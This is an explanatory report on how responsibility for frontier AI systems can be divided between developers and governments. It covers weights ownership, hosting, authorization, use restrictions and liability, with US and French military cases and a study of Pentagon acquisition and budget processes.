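# How a Government Takes Over Responsibility for a Frontier AI System from Its Developer

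## What responsibility for an AI system consists of and how it can be divided

Governments now do part of their work with artificial intelligence that private companies build, own and keep changing. The most capable of these systems run on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models of their time. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains the model and usually keeps operating it while civil servants and soldiers use it. Sometimes a government takes over some of the company's role, for instance by putting a copy of the model on its own computers or accepting the legal risk of what the model does. The handover is seldom complete, because responsibility for an AI system is a set of powers and duties that can be divided among organizations.

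A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model's output is close to what its developer wants. The numbers then stay fixed, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. They can also alter the model by training it further on their own examples, a process called fine-tuning.

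Most users never have a copy of the model's weights. They send requests over a network to computers that the developer or its cloud supplier runs. The developer can therefore replace the model overnight, tighten the filters around it or stop the service, and the change reaches every customer at once. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic could do without visiting any customers.

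A developer cannot remotely update a copy of its model on an isolated government machine. The model stays as it was on the day of installation, flaws included, until somebody brings in a replacement and the operator agrees to install it. The computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for example, have no link to the wider internet. In May 2025 OpenAI representatives arrived there under armed guard with the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Isolation also means that the government must wait for the next delivery to get improvements that ordinary customers receive automatically.

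### The seven parts of responsibility

Responsibility for an AI system can be divided into seven parts: owning the weights, hosting them, changing them, authorizing the system to operate, deciding what people may use it for, paying for it, and answering for harm. Each can move from the developer to the government without the others.

Owning the weights means having the legal right to copy, alter, license and sell them. A government can store a copy of the weights on its own disks without owning them, if it holds the copy under a license. In American contracts, what the government may do with the weights depends largely on its data rights, which are its legal rights in software and technical data that it paid for.

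Hosting means running the weights on computers one controls, and it comes in degrees. At one end, the developer serves the model from data centers it chooses. In between, an agency can install a model in a section of a commercial cloud that the cloud company reserves for government. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Gov for this purpose, and agencies set it up themselves in Microsoft's government cloud, according to GovCIO's *How Federal Agencies Are Building Secure, Mission-Ready GPTs*. The agency manages the installation, and Microsoft supplies the cloud. At the other end, the model runs on a computer in a government building behind a fence, like the one at Los Alamos.

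Responsibility for changing the model covers fine-tuning it, replacing it with a new version, and adjusting the software around it, such as classifiers, smaller programs that inspect requests and answers and block some of them. These changes determine how the system will behave in the future. Whoever hosts a model can usually refuse a change, but may lack the skill or the legal right to make one.

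Authorization is inherently a government function. Before software may run on an American government network, a named official has to accept the security risk in writing, in a document called an authorization to operate. That official's decision applies only to that network. In April 2025 the US Army blocked NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the Air Force had built and authorized, from all Army networks. Gabriel Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the decision was his. Defense Department policy encourages commands to honor one another's authorizations but does not require them to. So even after the government has taken over a system completely, officials may disagree about whether to allow it on their networks.

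Both the government and the developer claim the right to decide how the system is used. The government sets missions and gives orders, while the developer may write limits into the contract. The best-known dispute over use was between Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025). Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Anthropic wanted to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed to use the system for "all lawful purposes" and, when talks failed, designated the company a supply chain risk.

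Responsibility for paying can be divided, since training, daily operation and upkeep are separate costs that can fall on separate budgets. NIPRGPT was free to its users because the Air Force paid for it. Chiulli gave this arrangement as one reason for the Army's distrust. Nobody could tell him what would happen when the project had to move from research money to the funds that keep a finished system running.

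Answering for harm means compensating the injured and taking the blame. A contract can require one party to pay for another's mistake. It can also leave responsibility with individuals. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) made each user responsible for checking whether the chatbot's answers were true.

### Four arrangements

The four arrangements for dividing responsibility differ mainly in who owns the model's weights and who runs the computers that hold them. In a developer-run arrangement, the company owns the model and operates it as a service. In a government-hosted one, the company still owns the model, but a copy runs on the government's computers. In a contractor-run arrangement, the government owns the model and the facility and hires a company to operate both. In a government-run one, the government owns both and public employees operate them. The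 table shows who usually holds each part of the responsibility, though real contracts depart from it.

| Part of responsibility | Developer-run | Government-hosted | Contractor-run | Government-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the weights | Developer | Developer | Government | Government |
| Hosting them | Developer or its cloud supplier | Government | Contractor's staff, on government property | Government |
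| Changing them | Developer, at any time | Developer prepares changes, government lets them in | Contractor, for the government | Government |
| Authorizing operation | Government, for its own networks | Government | Government | Government |
| Deciding uses | Government, within the developer's terms | Government, within the license | Government sets missions, contractor carries them out | Government |
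| Paying | Government buys a service, developer funds training | Government pays for machines and any license fee | Government reimburses costs, with or without a fee | Government |
| Answering for harm | Divided by contract and law | Divided by contract and law | Government, where it has agreed to indemnify the contractor | Government |

Authorization is the only row with the same entry in every column. The bottom row is the least predictable because it depends on what the parties negotiated.

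OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026 is a developer-run arrangement, even though the models work inside a classified network. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* sets out the terms that OpenAI made public. OpenAI delivers the models only through the cloud. It keeps full discretion over its safety stack, the protective layers around the model, and continues to run and update the classifiers. It supplies no version without safety training and puts nothing on edge devices, meaning computers in the field. Its own security-cleared engineers stay involved. The military may use the system for lawful purposes, subject to red lines on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI argued that it could enforce those limits better if it kept control of the safety stack.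 The argument is sound as far as it goes, because a company that updates the classifiers every week can enforce limits in a way that a written clause alone can't, but this also makes the customer depend on the company every day.

### Developer-owned models on government machines

The Los Alamos installation is the clearest American example of government hosting. In January 2025, OpenAI committed to working with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on a supercomputer called Venado (*Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). Researchers from three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. By late August, Venado had moved to a classified network and was running the model there, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA,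 2025), which oversees the three laboratories. The model is o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

Hosting moved, but OpenAI kept ownership of the model. It announced a deployment and a partnership, not a sale of the weights, and its announcement gives no price or schedule for updates. The transfer of hosting still brought real power, because the decision to move the Venado computer to a secure network also determined who could use OpenAI's model on it and for what. Vox reports that the move cut off a number of scientific projects that had been using Venado, since the machine now served weapons research.

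OpenAI still kept some say in how the model is used. It promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, with advice from its own researchers who hold clearances. It is hard to judge from outside how much this review matters in practice. OpenAI cannot see into the closed machine, so it has to rely on what the laboratory tells its cleared staff, and it cannot shut the model off remotely if it objects to what it learns. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by how quickly people there became dependent on the model.

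The government owns Los Alamos but a contractor operates it, so the people who run Venado from day to day are the contractor's employees, not civil servants. A separate company owns the weights, the government owns the machine, and the contractor employs the staff. "Government-hosted" is still the right label because the government controls the site and the network.

France's armed forces have made a similar division with the French developer Mistral AI. The Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement with the company on January 8, 2026. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) reports that the agreement covers the forces, the ministry's directorates and services, and affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the national aerospace research office. The ministry's defense AI agency, AMIAD, oversees it. Army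 Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* adds that the three-year contract took effect with a notification on December 16, 2025, and that the ministry has not disclosed the price. The agreement followed a memorandum that AMIAD signed in March 2025, which the ministry presented as a move toward closer strategic ties with Mistral.

Mistral said that its products would run on France's own infrastructure and that this would ensure "full control over critical data and technologies." Hosting does give the ministry control over data, but only partial control over the technology, because Mistral also said that it would itself fine-tune models on defense data to meet operational needs. If Mistral stopped doing that work, the ministry would presumably still have running models, but it would need other people able and entitled to adapt them.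 Army Recognition reads the deal as keeping control over both data and model behavior in French hands. Control over behavior does stay in France, but it seems to rest mostly with the company rather than the state.

The relationship has since deepened on the research side. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists joint work on robotics, embedded systems and models that handle more than text, along with turning key products into finished military tools. French civilian ministries began with a much more limited arrangement. Under the French Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), the state's digital directorate was to test Mistral's proprietary models in various government digital products until June 2026. A ministry that tests a model for a fixed period takes on little responsibility beyond paying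 for the test and choosing what to try.

### Government ownership with a contractor in charge

No government is publicly known to have put a commercial frontier model under a contractor-run arrangement, so the best evidence comes from nuclear weapons. *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*, from Sandia National Laboratories, traces this arrangement to the Manhattan Project. The federal government owned the site, buildings and equipment at Los Alamos, and the University of California supplied the managers and employees. Sixteen of the Department of Energy's seventeen laboratories work this way today.

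Sandia, in Albuquerque, changed operators in 1949. It began in 1945 as a division of Los Alamos that assembled bomb components, and the University of California managed it reluctantly. The university's regents held that an academic institution should not do ordnance work in peacetime, and they asked to be released. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then ran the weapons program, wanted factory management and chose the telephone company AT&T. Sandia Lab News' *Exceptional service in the national interest* (2019) gives the dates. President Truman wrote to AT&T's president on May 13, 1949, and the company accepted on July 1. On August 29 the Commission, the university and AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, signed what they called the "Takeover Agreement". A new subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, assumed management on November 1.

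The process took under six months from letter to handover, partly because so little changed hands. The government owned the laboratory before and after, and nearly all the staff stayed. Furman (1988), in *Contracting in the National Interest*, counts 1,742 employees on the first day, of whom 14 had come from the Bell System, the AT&T group of companies. Sandia Corporation owned no land or buildings. Its only assets were the $1,000 that Delaware and New Mexico required of a new corporation, which it put into savings bonds.

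The contract divided the remaining parts with unusual clarity. The government reimbursed nearly every cost, and the company took no profit or fee. The Commission kept responsibility for security rules. It could call for any drawing, record or memorandum the company produced, and it alone decided who would hold the patents on inventions made there. In return, the company got wide freedom in daily management, under the broad standard of "good industrial practice".

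Two clauses were hard to negotiate, and both bear on AI. One concerned the fee. General James McCormack of the Commission wanted to pay AT&T a fee so that the government would have grounds to criticize the work and could make the company pay for its blunders. He saw that payment and accountability go together, because the government cannot take profit away from a contractor that earns none. AT&T refused the fee and prevailed. It feared a reputation for profiting from weapons, and its negotiator, Fred Lack, argued that a company working for nothing should be free to do the work as it chose.

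The other clause concerned liability. Western Electric's lawyers insisted that the company was acting as an instrument of the government and could not bear the risk of an atomic accident. The Commission agreed to cover the contractor's liability to third parties for injury and damage, even when the contractor's own negligence had caused it, with a narrow exception for willful misconduct or bad faith by the corporation's controlling officers. The Comptroller General, the government's chief auditor, did not object and accepted that the sums might exceed the contract's $10 million limit. If a careless Sandia engineer had injured someone, the Treasury would therefore have covered the damages, although no government employee had done anything wrong.

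Sandia is a good precedent for how a government could organize responsibility for an AI system, but a weak one for how it would acquire the technology. It shows that a government can own a sensitive technical enterprise for decades while changing the company that runs it. Martin Marietta, later Lockheed Martin, replaced AT&T's subsidiary Western Electric in 1993, and a Honeywell subsidiary took over in 2017. But the government had paid for the bomb from the start and owned the designs. A frontier developer has trained its model with private money for a commercial market, so it would have to sell or surrender technology it owns, which AT&T never had to do.

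A closer analogue is a pilot project, far from the frontier, at Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. The three laboratories used NNSA funds to train a prototype language model because commercial models often did poorly on their specialized questions. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes the method, federated learning. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on data it is not allowed to share. The laboratories then exchange only the weights, which software averages into a single model for the next round of training. A memorandum among the laboratories' executives made this exchange possible. Contractors' employees host and change the model, and the government pays for it. Apart from the open-source tools the team used, no commercial developer has a claim over the result.

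### The Air Force's own chatbot

Of the American cases, NIPRGPT is the closest to a government-run system. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed the chatbot, named after the Pentagon's unclassified network, NIPRNet, and released it in June 2024. The laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* calls it an "experimental bridge", a tool for staff to learn on while commercial products went through security reviews. More than 700,000 people across the Pentagon eventually used it.

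The government plainly held most parts of the responsibility for NIPRGPT. The Air Force described it as its own system and gave it an authorization to operate that allowed it to handle controlled but unclassified information. A military red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, tested the infrastructure and the models. The Pentagon's information systems agency watched for intrusions. The Air Force also wrote the terms of use and paid for the system.

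It is unclear who owned the weights of the models NIPRGPT used. Press reports at the launch said the laboratory ran open-source models, which it had not trained, on its own equipment. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, the Air Force never disclosed which models it used, but they reportedly included customized versions of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*, an Air Force spokesperson described the platform as a set of commercial tools that industry and the laboratory had integrated together. Each account may have been true at a different time, since a platform can change the models it uses. If NIPRGPT did use Gemini or Claude, the Air Force owned and ran the chatbot, while Google or Anthropic owned the model that generated its answers.

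NIPRGPT's shutdown also shows how much a government takes on when it runs a service itself. The Air Force had planned to close it in 2026. But on December 9, 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform for commercial models, and the Air Force then gave users three weeks' notice that NIPRGPT would shut down on December 31, when its contract ran out. Users would lose their chat histories, and their uploaded files would not transfer. DefenseScoop found that the Air Force had supplied no export tool. Users of a commercial service could blame the vendor for this, but NIPRGPT's users had no vendor to complain to because the operator and the customer belonged to the same department.

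### An open-weight download and a government-tuned copy

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If a ministry installs one in its own data center, the ministry hosts the model, can fine-tune it, authorizes it, chooses its uses and pays the running costs. The ministry will also find it hard to blame anyone else for harm. But it does not own the weights in the ordinary sense, because the developer wrote the license and thousands of others have the same file.

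Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government is in the strongest position when it holds its own copy of a system, because no vendor can withdraw it. Grogan is right about withdrawal, and this suggests a better test of responsibility than formal title. The test is whether the government can lawfully keep, run and alter its copy without asking anybody. A ministry with a permissive license can do all three, so its system counts as government-run. If the license forbids military use or alteration, the system doesn't count as government-run, even if the ministry stores the file securely on its own disks.

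Grogan's larger claim, that open-weight models have caught up with the best proprietary ones, is less certain. In late 2026 the best open-weight models still trail by some months, and most of them are Chinese, as Grogan notes, which limits their appeal to Western militaries. The Air Force stressed that NIPRGPT had never loaded a model from a "nation state actor".

It would also be odd to call the download a transfer, because the developer never had any responsibility for the ministry's system to hand over. Nobody briefs the ministry's engineers or is obliged to fix the system for them. The ministry has all the duties of an owner from the first day, which is more than the Pentagon has with any of its commercial suppliers, and it may have taken them on without anyone deciding that it should.

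A proprietary model tuned for government use is harder to classify. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, originally xAI's model, to GenAI.mil, MeriTalk reported. Vincent calls them "government-tuned", which doesn't specify who did the tuning. Records that a news outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit give a hint. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom decline a request. A customer who asks for this sets a specification and leaves the developer to produce a model that meets it.

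On that reading, the military version stays developer-run. The government has influenced how the model behaves, as any large customer might, but it has not gained the ability to make further changes itself. It would gain that ability if Pentagon engineers did the fine-tuning on a copy in their own data center. The developer would still own the original weights, which would make up almost all of the new model. The contract would determine who owned the changes and who was responsible if the tuned model caused harm, since each side could blame the other's share of the training.

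American policy now favors taking over such parts of responsibility one at a time. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, directs defense and intelligence agencies to customize commercial models, or build their own, where available products fall short. It also calls for contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, according to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). Neither instruction requires the government to own a model's weights.

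### Regulation and testing

A government can put great pressure on a developer without taking over any of its work, as the US government did twice in June 2026. The order against Anthropic was an export control. Shortly afterwards, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it at first to a small group of partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer."

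Only one of the seven parts of responsibility for GPT-5.6 shifted in those weeks. The government gained a sweeping veto over who could use the model, but no official had to keep the service running, repair it or fund it. OpenAI still owned the weights, hosted the model, could retrain it and paid for all of this. It would also have faced the claims if the model had caused damage.

Testing before release transfers even less responsibility. An executive order from the same month asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government review 30 days before release. Government testers may learn a lot about a model this way, and their findings may delay its release. But the developer's engineers still have to fix any flaw the testers find, and the public still uses the developer's copy of the model.

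John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, called the June measures a power grab. Whether they were is arguable. Brad Carson, who leads a political committee that favors AI safety rules, objected to how arbitrarily the government had acted, but compared the Anthropic order to the recall of a dangerous product. His comparison fits the division of responsibility well, because a carmaker that has to recall a car still owns the design, pays for the repair and answers to the injured. A takeover in the sense used here begins when the government takes on some of those duties, whether by agreement, as at Los Alamos, or by compulsion, of which nationalization is the extreme form.

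Some government orders make it unclear who is responsible for a model. An order to withdraw a model leaves the developer in charge of it. But if the government ordered the developer to retrain the model to a government specification and timetable, officials would decide how the model behaved while the developer still held the weights and paid the bills. It would then be hard to leave responsibility for harm entirely with the company, even if the contract still did so.

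## How military acquisition differs from buying commercial AI

A government that wants any responsibility for a commercial AI system usually starts by buying access to it. The US military buys under rules that Congress and the Pentagon wrote mainly for ships, aircraft and missiles, which have few other buyers and must work for decades. AI developers, by contrast, are used to selling monthly subscriptions that customers can cancel.

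Military staff write down what a new missile must do, and companies then compete to build it. An AI developer decides what its next model should do, mostly with businesses and the public in mind, and the military chooses among the finished products. The military can still ask for changes, as it did when it wanted a tool from OpenAI that would seldom refuse a request, but by then the developer has made the main design decisions.

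The missile also gets its own line in the defense budget. Its managers request the money, and Congress starts voting on it years before the first delivery. A business buying an AI service pays from its current budget and can often start using the service the same day.

A missile has no market price, so the buyer works one out from the contractor's costs, and on large contracts the Truth in Negotiations Act requires the contractor to hand over accurate cost data. An AI developer sets a price per user or per unit of text, and large customers negotiate discounts. The Pentagon already buys ordinary software this way. MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Issues New IT Category Management Policy* mentions a $9.7 billion agreement with Dell for Microsoft products in May 2026 and a $7 billion agreement with Oracle. Cost-based pricing would suit a frontier model badly because much of the expense is in training, and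 it would be hard to decide how much of that to charge to one customer.

A fighter jet may fly for forty years, with a major upgrade every few years. The military therefore plans repair, spare parts and training for the jet's whole service life, and the Department of War's November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* still calls for such plans. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, release new models every few months and retire old ones, often within a year or two. A customer who builds procedures around one model has to rebuild them when the developer retires it.

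The last difference is whose contract terms apply. Defense contracts carry many clauses that no commercial customer would ask for, while an AI company expects customers to accept its terms of service. Congress has recently moved to limit the defense clauses. According to Mondaq's *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests*, the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires a list of the defense-only clauses that may apply to commercial products and bars the Pentagon from imposing any others on commercial subcontractors. For AI, however, the Pentagon has insisted on a clause of its own that allows "any lawful use".

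### The budget cycle

The Pentagon plans its spending through a process called Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced in 1961 under a slightly different name. Each cycle typically begins more than two years before the year in which the money will be spent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The process produces the Pentagon's part of the president's annual budget request and updates a five-year funding plan.

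Suppose an Army office finds in December 2026 that it needs a new AI system and can't pay for it with money it already has. Fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026, and the Army settled its budget request for that year long ago. The 2028 request is nearly finished and is due to go to Congress early in 2027, so the office has to aim for fiscal year 2029.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The office identifies the need |
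| Early 2027 | The defense secretary's staff gives the services planning guidance |
| Spring and summer 2027 | The Army builds its five-year program and decides whether to include the system |
| Autumn 2027 | The secretary's staff and the White House budget office review the Army's proposal |
| February 2028 | The president sends Congress the request for fiscal year 2029 |
| February to September 2028 | Committees hold hearings and Congress votes on the money |
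| October 1, 2028 | Fiscal year 2029 begins and the office can start spending |

That takes 22 months if nothing goes wrong. Congress often misses the October deadline and passes a stopgap budget instead. Stopgap budgets normally rule out new programs, so the wait can last into 2029.

An office that wrote a funding request around GPT-4.5's abilities in February 2025, then waited 22 months for the money, would have received it in December 2026 for a system several generations out of date. Three companies made ten major releases between February and December 2025: OpenAI released GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2; Anthropic released Claude 3.7, Claude 4 and Claude Opus 4.5; and Google released Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 followed by June 2026.

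The comparison is a little unfair to the budget process, because a sensible office would request money for AI services in general and choose the model later. There are also faster sources of money. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* describes both sides of this argument. The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, complained in 2019 that the process needs at least two years of lead time and hinders digital technology. Defenders reply that the Pentagon can move money between accounts, amend its request or ask Congress for supplemental funding. The Pentagon has done something like this for AI, with a 2026 strategy that draws on money from the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large 2025 spending and tax law, and on a reserve held back from other budgets.

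The defenders are right that the Pentagon can buy quickly when its leaders care enough. But an ordinary program office can't count on that kind of attention, and one-off money pays for a start without promising anything for the years after. The total is no longer small, either. The Pentagon's portfolio for AI and autonomous systems reached $13.4 billion in fiscal year 2026, according to Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*

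In 2024, a commission set up by Congress recommended replacing the Pentagon's entire budget process (Congressional Research Service, 2024). So far, the Pentagon has promised to pursue only the recommendations, out of 28, that make money easier to move. For fiscal year 2027, the House Armed Services Committee proposed sections on reforming the budget process for software and on deploying AI models rapidly.

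### The software acquisition pathway

Congress had already told the Pentagon, in the defense act for fiscal year 2020, to create one or more separate acquisition pathways for software. The act exempted them from the rules for major weapons programs and, for the time being, from the joint review of requirements, as JD Supra's *DOD Mandates Use of Software Acquisition Pathway for Software Development Procurements* explains. The governing instruction, the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020), took effect in October 2020 and was still current in mid-2026, judging by the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the pathway the preferred route for all software development in the department's business and weapon systems.

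The pathway has two phases. In the planning phase, the program office and the future users agree on what the software is for and how much time the users will give to the project. The office then writes strategies for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software, determines what rights to the code it needs, and estimates the cost. A senior official, the decision authority, reviews these documents and decides whether work can start. They may be drafts, since the office is supposed to keep revising them.

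In the execution phase, developers build the software in short cycles and show it to users as they go. They begin with a minimum viable product, an early version that is good enough to learn from. If it isn't good enough for real operations, they develop a "minimum viable capability release" that is. The Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* quotes the instruction's requirement that, for applications, this release reach an operational setting within one year of the program first committing money to development. New releases must follow at least annually, with security fixes in between as needed. Users also assess every year whether the software has been worth the money.

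One year is fast by military standards, but the year begins only when there is money to commit. The Army office in the example above could meet every deadline and still deliver its first release in October 2029, almost three years after it noticed the need. Annual releases are also slow for a system built on a frontier model, although a program can release more often.

A more basic limitation is that the pathway suits custom software, such as a system that an integrator like Palantir builds around a model. It suits a subscription to a finished chatbot less well, because the government has little to develop and the vendor sets the schedule.

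Lugo and Davis, both at Purdue University, tested how well the pathway handles AI. They took two hypothetical programs, one for AI and one for conventional software, through the planning phase on paper and checked whether official guidance gave the office direction at each decision. The guidance worked well for building in modules and for general cybersecurity. It was weak or missing on where training data came from, how to trace a model's history, what to do when performance drifts, and when to retrain. Some of the missing advice existed elsewhere, scattered across about twenty policy documents that an office might have to consult. Lugo and Davis recommend a branch of the pathway for AI rather than a new pathway. Their method can find gaps in the guidance but can't measure how often those gaps affect real programs, and experienced offices may well have worked out their own answers.

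### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The House Armed Services Committee argues in *Reforming Acquisition to Deliver for Our Warfighters* that reform is needed because new equipment can take more than a decade to arrive, by which time the threat has changed and the technology is old. In response, the Pentagon's November 2025 strategy changes how a purchase starts. Officials are to describe an operational problem and let companies propose and demonstrate solutions, instead of writing a detailed specification first. They should also accept a product that arrives sooner but misses some requirements. On January 15, 2026, the Pentagon replaced its joint requirements system, JCIDS, with a new process.

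The strategy also gives more power to fewer people. Portfolio acquisition executives, each in charge of a group of related programs, can trade one requirement against another and shift priorities among their programs. Congress wrote the new post into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025.

The same act strengthens the preference for commercial products. *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes*, from GovCIO Media & Research, reports that contracting officers must put commercial products first and justify any other choice with market research. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, interprets the change as turning commercial buying from a preference into the department's procedural starting point. An officer who wants a custom-built chatbot, for example, now has to explain why ChatGPT or Gemini would not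 meet the need.

Some of these provisions are not yet in force because they depend on new regulations, which can take two to four years or longer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*, a law firm's guide to the act. The reforms also improve requirements and contracting more than funding. The most useful exception is in another Pentagon memorandum of January 2026, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* summarizes. Under this memorandum, every portfolio executive must set aside an "Innovation Insertion Increment", money for adding new technology and software at short notice, starting with the budget for fiscal year 2028. If Congress agrees, the Army office in the example could draw on this money from October 2027, a year earlier than by the normal route.

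### The 30-day rule

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed a department-wide AI strategy. He wrote that the department could not be "working off models that are months or years old" and told the Pentagon's AI office to agree on a schedule with vendors for getting the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. The strategy makes this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition" (Department of War, 2026).

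The rule is weaker than it sounds because it is an order to an office inside the department and affects companies only through future purchases. A vendor that takes 45 days breaks no law, though it may lose the next competition to a faster vendor. Hegseth also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" and made them a primary criterion alongside speed. Holland & Knight expects the rule to shift vendor selection toward companies that update often.

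Hegseth did not settle what happens when the government itself causes the delay, as it often does. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, writes that each military service needs three to six months or longer to authorize software for its networks, which alone makes the 30 days impossible under normal procedures. Hegseth's remedy was a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused a delay, and proposes a permanent certification route that all the services would accept. The Pentagon is also testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to do some of the authorization paperwork.

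Even so, the department has been much slower. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* contrasts the new target with the 18 months Microsoft took to bring GPT-4 to its top-secret government cloud.

### GenAI.mil

The largest trial of buying AI commercially is GenAI.mil, the chatbot platform that displaced the Air Force's NIPRGPT. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and is one of seven priority projects in Hegseth's strategy. By January 9 it had more than 800,000 unique users, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. By July it had 1.7 million, more than half of the department's roughly three million personnel. No custom-built military system spreads that fast, but a unique user may have logged in only once, and some had little choice because the Navy ordered its commands to move to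 the platform by April 30.

Adding a second supplier took longer. On February 9, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that its chatbot would join the platform. Edwards (2026) reported in *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July* that an OpenAI manager in June expected a July launch. The military version, ChatGPT Mil, went live on August 31, 203 days after the announcement. According to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, the launch followed months of security testing. A former defense official said that such testing involves the Pentagon's information systems agency and the National Security Agency, which specializes in codes and electronic spying. Grok also joined the platform on August 31.

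The best public evidence on the 30-day rule is mixed. Any model that OpenAI released to the public between February and the end of July missed the deadline on GenAI.mil, because no version of ChatGPT was there yet. But admitting a new supplier involves work that later updates may not need. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that users of Maven, Palantir's military intelligence and targeting system, had seen newer versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. He gave no dates, so it is impossible to tell whether updates arrive within 30 days.

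The Pentagon says that offering several models protects it from depending on one vendor. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that officials had also promised Anthropic's Claude, but the dispute over its use ended that plan. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the supplier might have fallen behind.

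GenAI.mil has helped some users. The Pentagon told Congress that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, work that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months (Military Times, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, 2026). The department chose this example and had a strong incentive to pick a favorable one, but the saving would be impressive even at half the size.

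Other users complain about missing features. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription was worth four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil gave this official no API (the connection through which other programs send requests to a model), didn't work inside the official's email, and didn't let the official build agents. The last complaint is odd because Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, had said in the summer that the platform supported more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Perhaps the two meant different things by "agent". Stanley may have counted chatbots with saved instructions, which can't do much without access to a person's mail, files and other software.

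The complaints point to a limit on buying commercially. The Pentagon can buy much the same model as a business does, but a business also connects it to everything else its staff use. On a military network, someone has to approve each connection because an attacker could use it to get in. ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot that users set up for particular tasks), and the Pentagon promised more features over time. A separate military edition can also fall behind the public one, because OpenAI has to prepare each new feature twice.

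### When a stable version is worth waiting for

According to Hegseth's strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Hegseth offered no evidence for this ranking, but there is a reasonable case for it. An old model makes mistakes that a newer one avoids, and attackers have had longer to study its weaknesses. An adversary who updates monthly would gain an advantage over a force that updates every two years.

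The case against frequent model updates is that a test result applies only to the model tested. Suppose a logistics unit spends three months checking how often a model misreads supply messages and finds the error rate acceptable. The developer then replaces the model. The new one may be better on average but worse at reading supply messages, and the unit won't know until it tests again. If a new model arrives every three months, the unit will always have either an untested model or a superseded one.

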